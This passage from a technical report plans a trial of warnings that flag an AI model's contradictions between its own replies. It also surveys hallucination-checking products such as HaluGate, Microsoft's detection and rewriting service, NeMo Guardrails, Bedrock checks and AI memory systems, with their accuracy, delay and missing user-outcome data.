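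The 35,000 conversations would also produce about 2,700 false alarms. People who don't know which group a conversation belongs to should label every flag and check which answers are right. This is a lot of work, but the false alarms matter as much as the real contradictions. With about 1,370 false alarms per group, the trial could detect a rise in the rejection of correct answers from 15% to about 19%.

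The team running a live product usually can't see whether a user accepted an answer. They can ask a short question at the end, such as "Which dose would you go with?", but only some users will reply, and the warning may affect who does. It is easier to record whether users open sources or ask follow-up questions, but these actions show only that users checked, not that they reached the right answer.

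The builder should choose the outcomes before the trial begins:

| Outcome | Where to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that are correct | All flagged conversations, including false alarms | This is the overall benefit or harm. |
| Wrong answers accepted | Real contradictions | The warning exists to reduce this. |
| Correct answers rejected | Mostly false alarms | A warning that only spreads doubt will raise it. |
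| Wrong answers accepted without a warning | A fact-checked sample of unflagged replies | A rise suggests that users take silence as approval. |
| Sources opened, follow-up questions and time spent | All flagged conversations | These show whether people check or just guess. |
| Confidence in right and wrong decisions | All flagged conversations | People should be less sure when they are wrong. |

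The fourth outcome requires separate fact-checking. If 10% of unflagged replies contain an error, finding 150 wrong replies in each group means checking about 1,500.

Bo and colleagues combine two of these outcomes by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. This ratio is a convenient summary, but it can improve when decisions don't. Suppose people without a warning follow 90 of 100 right answers and 80 of 100 wrong ones, while people with a warning follow 70 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. The ratio rises from 1.13 to 1.17, but if each question has only two possible answers, both groups make 110 correct decisions out of 200. The builder should therefore report both rates as well as the ratio.

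A smaller trial with contradictions planted by researchers is worth running before a live one. With one real contradiction per participant, 300 people are enough for two groups. Most of the tasks should contain no contradiction, and some of the warnings should be false, because if every warning is correct, participants will learn to trust warnings more than users should. The researchers could also vary the share of false warnings between participants to measure how quickly people stop responding to warnings.

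The live trial should then run long enough for the same users to see many warnings. At one warning every 16 days, a user needs more than five months to see ten. Comparing how users respond to the first and tenth warnings would show whether they still read them, but only if the comparison includes users who have switched the warnings off.

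## What products have built and tried

A search of Google's help pages for Gemini and the developer documentation of NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon found no assistant that warns users about contradictions within a conversation. The search didn't cover the help pages for ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, so one of them may have such a feature. If so, a team planning to test this kind of warning could learn a lot from that company's results.

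Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* instead gives users a general notice that Gemini may produce inaccurate information and that they should double-check its responses.

The closest products mostly compare a reply with something like a document or a newly sampled reply, rather than with the assistant's earlier replies. Their makers also had to deal with false alarms and delay, so anyone building a contradiction detector can still borrow from them.

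### HaluGate: checking replies against tool results

HaluGate checks whether a reply agrees with data the assistant looked up in the same session. The open-source project vLLM announced it on 14 December 2025 as part of its Semantic Router, software that sits between an application and its language models.

In the main example in vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The assistant calls a tool, meaning that it sends a request to another program, and gets back the years 1887 to 1889 and a height of 330 metres. It then answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles this in three steps:

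1. A small classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether it asks for facts. A request for a poem about autumn goes no further.
2. A detector that works like LettuceDetect marks the passages of the reply that the tool result doesn't seem to support, with a default threshold of 0.8. Here, these are "1950" and "500 meters".
3. An NLI model compares each passage with the tool result. A contradiction gets a severity of 4 and an unsupported claim gets 2. If the tool result entails the passage, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm.

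The last step is needed because the detector is mediocre alone. Its F1 on unsupported text is 59%, and the vLLM team reports that it misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. Even if the NLI model removed every wrong flag and kept every right one, recall would stay at about 53%, and F1 would rise only to about 69%. The announcement doesn't give a score for the two steps together. The team also tried a single model to both find unsupported text and classify the problem, but its F1 was only 21.7%.

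The prompt classifier was right on 96.4% of its validation examples. It is mainly meant to save computing time by skipping checks on non-factual prompts, and vLLM reports an efficiency gain of 72.2% on workloads where about 35% of prompts are non-factual. That figure is hard to interpret, since skipping 35% of the checks would save at most 35% of the work if all checks took equal computing time. Perhaps the skipped prompts had much longer contexts.

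Classifying prompts to decide which replies to check can also miss errors. HaluGate treats "Debug this Python code" as needing no check, but the reply could still misstate what a tool returned about a software library.

**Delay.** The whole check adds 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile, on an ordinary processor. The detector accounts for most of this, taking 45 ms at the median. Its running time grows with the length of the tool results, to about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens and 365 ms for 16,000, so the 76 and 162 ms figures apply to short tool results. Even 365 ms is short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM gives as a typical time for generating a reply.

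**What happens to a flagged reply.** The developer chooses one of four actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Header | The reply goes through with warning data attached, which the application can read but the user doesn't see |
| Body | HaluGate inserts a warning into the reply |
| Block | The user gets an error message instead of the reply |
| None | HaluGate only logs the problem |

In the Eiffel Tower example, the header lists the two wrong passages and reports two contradictions with a maximum severity of 4. The application could use this to show a notice, send the reply to a human reviewer or keep a record. Leaving that choice to the application makes sense because its developers know whether the user is asking about a monument or a medicine. However, the user sees no warning unless someone writes the code to display it.

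HaluGate can't check a claim without a tool result. If a model gives 1900 as Einstein's year of birth and hasn't called a tool, HaluGate only adds a header marking the reply as factual but unverified. If an assistant gave a starting dose of 200 mg for the invented drug D and later gave 400 mg, both replies would get this header, and HaluGate wouldn't compare the doses. An application that displayed the header as a notice would show it on every factual reply without a tool result, so it would work like a permanent disclaimer.

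A builder could try giving HaluGate the assistant's earlier replies in place of the tool results. Applications usually send the earlier messages with each request, so the router already has them. However, the detector would flag almost everything new in the conversation, as LettuceDetect would, so the NLI model would have to do nearly all the filtering. I would skip the detector and use only the NLI step, on pairs of claims about the same thing.

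### Microsoft's detection and rewriting service

The only results from live traffic come from Microsoft. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares a model's output, typically a summary, with its source document. The paper appeared in April 2025 in the industry track of NAACL, a conference on language technology.

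The team started by reading 500 outputs by hand and found hallucinations in 34. Only 5% of the errors that they could check against the source involved a new name or other entity. Looking for names that are missing from the source would therefore miss most errors, so the service combines three small detectors:

- A named-entity recogniser finds names, dates and similar items in the output that the source doesn't support.
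- A DeBERTa model trained for NLI compares the output with the source.
- A second DeBERTa model marks the individual words that seem to be wrong.

A set of decision trees, trained on about 10,000 examples, combines the scores into a single number. The developers set one threshold on that number, chosen to favour precision.

On 1,400 human-labeled summaries, the word-level detector did as well as GPT-4, with an F1 of 63.7% against 63.1%, and took 1.3 seconds per request against GPT-4's 7.9. The paper gives no F1 for the combined system on this test, so it doesn't show how much the combination adds.

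When the service flags an output, GPT-4 rewrites it. The team tested two prompts on 200 summaries. The first made GPT-4 analyse and rewrite the whole text, which fixed 66.0% of the hallucinations and took 587 output tokens on average. The second had it rewrite only the faulty sentences, which fixed 44.7% and took 130 tokens. The team favoured the second prompt as a better balance of quality, delay and cost.

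Microsoft first ran the detectors alone and blocked every flagged output, then added the rewriting step. The table gives figures based on a month of traffic.

| | Detection only | Detection and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sent for rewriting | 0% | 3.2% |
| Outputs blocked | 3.2% | 0.58% |
| Delay at the 95th percentile | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Delay at the 98th percentile | 2.4 s | 7.1 s |

Rewriting adds nearly five seconds, but only to the 3.2% of outputs that need it, so it doesn't affect 95th-percentile latency. It also reduced blocked outputs by about four-fifths.

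In a separate test on 630 bullet points from summaries, the service flagged 25. A human checker confirmed 15 of them (60%) and found that rewriting had fixed 10 of the 15. With so few flags, the true share of correct flags could be from about 41% to 77%. The paper doesn't report whether rewriting damaged any of the other 10 flagged points, which the checker considered correct.

On live traffic, GPT-4 agreed with more than 80% of the flags. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had trained the decision trees on GPT-4's labels, so the service would tend to repeat GPT-4's mistakes. But the human figure may be too low. The team examined 20 outputs on which GPT-4 and human annotators had disagreed, and found that the humans had missed an error in 10 and GPT-4 in 5.

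If 60% to 80% of flags are correct, a service that blocks 3.2% of outputs wrongly blocks about 0.6% to 1.3% of all outputs. That may be tolerable for summaries. A contradiction check would probably have much lower precision because contradictions are rarer, and blocking would then mostly remove good replies.

### Checks that developers can switch on

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding checks to an assistant, includes one that is fairly close to a contradiction warning. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the library samples two more replies to the user's request and uses a language model to check whether the original reply agrees with them. This is a small version of SelfCheckGPT, which used up to 20 samples.

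The developer can have the library block a reply that fails the check and tell the user that it doesn't know the answer, or show the reply with a warning. Developers can write their own warning, and the sample in the documentation reads, "The previous answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate." A user can't tell from this warning which part is doubtful or what the other replies contained. Quoting the parts that disagree would take extra code.

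Comparing a reply with two new samples often catches an answer that varies between samples, but usually misses a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Suppose a model gives 200 mg as D's starting dose 60% of the time, and a reply fails the check if either new sample has a different dose. A reply of 200 mg then fails 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the model gives the same wrong dose 95% of the time, a reply with that dose fails only about 10% of the time.

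As with SelfCheckGPT, a reply could also fail the check because it includes a true detail that the new samples leave out. NVIDIA gives no accuracy figures. It lets developers limit the check to certain questions, such as those about people, which avoids generating two extra replies for small talk.

A related NVIDIA check compares a reply with retrieved documents. According to its documentation, if the judge is a reasoning model and uses up its output tokens before reaching a verdict, the library gives the reply a score of 0 and blocks it. This is an easily overlooked source of false alarms, so a contradiction check should handle a missing verdict separately from a detected contradiction.

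Microsoft's Azure cloud offers developers groundedness detection, which compares a reply with sources the developer supplies. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower one that also explains it. Microsoft has optimised both modes for English only.

Microsoft's optional correction feature, still in preview, rewrites the reply to match the sources. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the assistant answers 5%. The source gives a rate of 4.5% "as of July 2024", and the corrected reply is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction drops the date, so a user who reads it later could mistake an old rate for the current one.

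Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, has two relevant checks. The first gives each reply one score for how well a supplied source supports it and another for its relevance to the question. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the developer sets a minimum for each score and chooses whether to block replies that score below it or only record them. The check's default version doesn't support conversational use, but a newer one does.

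The source can have up to 100,000 characters, enough for a long conversation. But AWS counts any new information as unsupported, so using the assistant's earlier replies as the source would cause the same problem as with HaluGate.

### Bedrock's logical check

Bedrock's other check, Automated Reasoning, can detect contradictions in the strict logical sense, though only about subjects that the developer has defined in advance. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and Bedrock turns it into formal rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees qualify for parental leave after more than 12 months. When an employee mentions working full-time for 18 months and the assistant confirms that they qualify, the check runs in two stages:

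1. Several language models independently translate the exchange into logic: full-time is true, months of service is 18, and eligible is true.
2. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the translation with the rules. Here it returns "valid".

The solver's result is reliable only if the translation is correct. The share of models that agree on a translation serves as a confidence score, and the developer sets the minimum score.

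One possible result is "impossible". It can mean that the text contradicts itself, as in "I'm full-time and also part-time", or that the company's own rules conflict, so somebody has to find out which. A careless definition can also create a false contradiction. If the developer defines customer type as either veteran or teacher, a customer who is both looks impossible. AWS recommends two separate yes-or-no properties in such cases.

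A builder could try submitting two of an assistant's replies together and checking for this result. AWS doesn't describe that use, and the approach would need a defined property for everything worth comparing. It might suit a pharmacy assistant that covers a fixed list of doses, but not a general assistant.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that the checks only report findings and never block a reply, so the user sees nothing unless the application acts on those findings. The checks also need the complete reply and work only in US English. AWS warns that they add delay but gives no figures.

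### Gemini's double-check button

Google once let Gemini users check individual statements in a reply against Google Search results. According to an older version of Google's help page, users could click a button under the reply to run the check. Gemini then highlighted statements in green if the search had found similar content, and in orange if it had found content that was probably different or nothing relevant.

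Users saw progress messages such as "Evaluating Gemini's statements" while they waited, according to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples.

The two meanings of orange call for different responses. Conflicting search results are a reason to doubt a statement, while a lack of results may only mean that the subject is obscure. A contradiction warning should therefore use a different colour from a notice that a statement couldn't be checked.

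The current page, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes only a button that opens a list of sources and related links, and not every reply has one. Google appears to have dropped the double-check button, though the page doesn't mention the change. Without usage figures, we can't conclude that users didn't want the button or that its highlights were unreliable.

### Products that remember facts

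Memory products store facts from conversations so that an assistant can use them later. Several check stored facts for conflicts, which makes them technically similar to a claim record. However, they mostly store what users say about themselves, and the checks usually serve to select which fact to use now, not to warn anyone.

Zep marks outdated facts as no longer valid but keeps them in its history. For each new fact, it uses a language model to find similar stored facts that the new one contradicts, and it can then record when those stopped being valid. In Zep's example, a user called Kendra loves Adidas shoes until a later message changes that. Zep notes that these dates don't establish that a fact is true.

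Letting the newer fact win makes sense for Kendra, who knows which shoes she likes, but not for an assistant's answers.

It is unclear how Mem0 now handles conflicting facts. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a system that extracts, consolidates and retrieves facts from conversations. According to MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, the original version used one model call to extract facts and another to compare each fact with similar memories and decide whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. The guide reports that a later rewrite removed the second call, so Mem0 now only adds facts. But Mem0's marketing material mentions automatic conflict resolution on its managed platform. The two accounts may concern different versions of the product, so a builder who needs this feature would need to test it.

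The original design would be risky for a contradiction check, because overwriting an old claim deletes one of the two statements that a warning needs to quote. MemoryPlugin also notes that a wrong comparison can silently delete a correct fact. Keeping everything avoids both problems, but the product must then choose between conflicting facts each time it answers a question.

Cognee's approach is closer to what a contradiction warning needs. In its *Resolve Conflicting Facts in Memory*, one document puts a project's budget at €2 million and another at €5 million. The software keeps both figures and flags the conflict. A five-star rating from a user doesn't change its answer, but an explicit correction does. Products should handle an assistant's contradictions the same way, because users can like an answer that is wrong.

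MindTwin, the product most like a contradiction warning, does show conflicts to people. It keeps what Panda calls a tension ledger, a list of unresolved conflicts in a team's conversations, and checks outgoing messages against the record. Its published results, including the 42% of contradictions caught in TWIST, cover only the message check. Nobody has published a score for the ledger, which is the part relevant here. Panda has designed a test for finding conflicts without a prompt, as the ledger is meant to do, but hasn't yet run it.

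### A proposed consistency checker

*AI Response Consistency Checker Detecting Cross-Response Contradictions in Generative Systems* (Bhatnagar, 2026) proposes software with almost the same aim as a contradiction warning. The software converts an assistant's replies into a common form, matches related content and calculates a "Consistency Risk Score", the likelihood of a material contradiction. The proposal appeared on 25 February 2026 on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where people publish inventions, and its abstract reports no tests.

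The design covers replies from different sessions as well as from one conversation, so it could have compared the counts Husk got for the e's in "seventeen", which were two in July and three in September. A product that did this would have to store claims between sessions, which raises privacy questions, and allow for facts that had changed in the meantime.

Bhatnagar intends the checker for company assistants and automated reports, where a score could help staff decide which replies to review. A score would be less useful to an ordinary user, who needs to know which two statements conflict.

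### Placement, delay and missing results

| Product | What it compares | Who sees the result | What its makers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluGate | Reply with tool results | Application or user, as the developer chooses | 59% F1 for the detector alone; 76–162 ms of delay |
| Microsoft's NAACL service | Output with its source document | User gets a rewritten output or none | 15 of 25 flags correct; 0.58% of outputs blocked after rewriting |
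| NeMo Guardrails | Reply with two new samples | User gets a warning or a refusal | No figures found |
| Azure groundedness detection | Reply with supplied sources | Application | No figures found |
| Bedrock grounding check | Reply with a supplied source and the question | Application, or user if it blocks the reply | No figures found |
| Bedrock Automated Reasoning | Exchange with a company's rules | Application | No figures found |
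| Gemini's double-check (apparently dropped) | Statements with search results | User who clicked the button | No figures found |
| Zep | New fact with similar stored facts | Application | No figures found for conflicts |
| Mem0 | New fact with stored memories, at least originally | Application | No figures found for conflicts |
| Cognee | Stored documents with each other | Application | No figures found for conflicts |
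| MindTwin | Stored statements with each other, and drafts with the record | The team | Draft check only: 42% of contradictions caught |
| Consistency checker | Replies with each other | Reviewers or users, if someone builds it | Nothing yet |

A check between the model and the application can stop a reply before the user reads it, but only if the application waits for the whole reply. Many assistants instead display text as the model generates it. AWS warns that its grounding check can then mark a reply as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

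HaluGate's header is a good model for connecting a detector to a product. The detector can return the two conflicting quotations, their positions and a severity rating, and the application's developers can choose what to display. The same detector could then trigger a prominent warning in a health app and only a log entry in a chat about films.

Microsoft's figures also support running a fast NLI model first and a slow judge only on what it flags, since rewriting delayed just 3.2% of outputs. A contradiction warning can appear after the reply, so its judge could be slower than one in a service that holds the text back until it has been checked.

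Evidence about users is missing for all of these products. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their service's value to customers is very hard to measure. They send copies of the same traffic through different versions of the service and have GPT-4 assess the results. This can show which version produces better text, but not whether it leads to better decisions, because each user sees only one version and GPT-4 assesses the text without using it to make decisions.

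None of the products searched has a contradiction warning, and the reason is also unclear. Companies may have tested one and found too many false alarms, or they may never have tried. The absence of a warning therefore isn't evidence that one would fail, but no published record of users' decisions suggests that one would work either.
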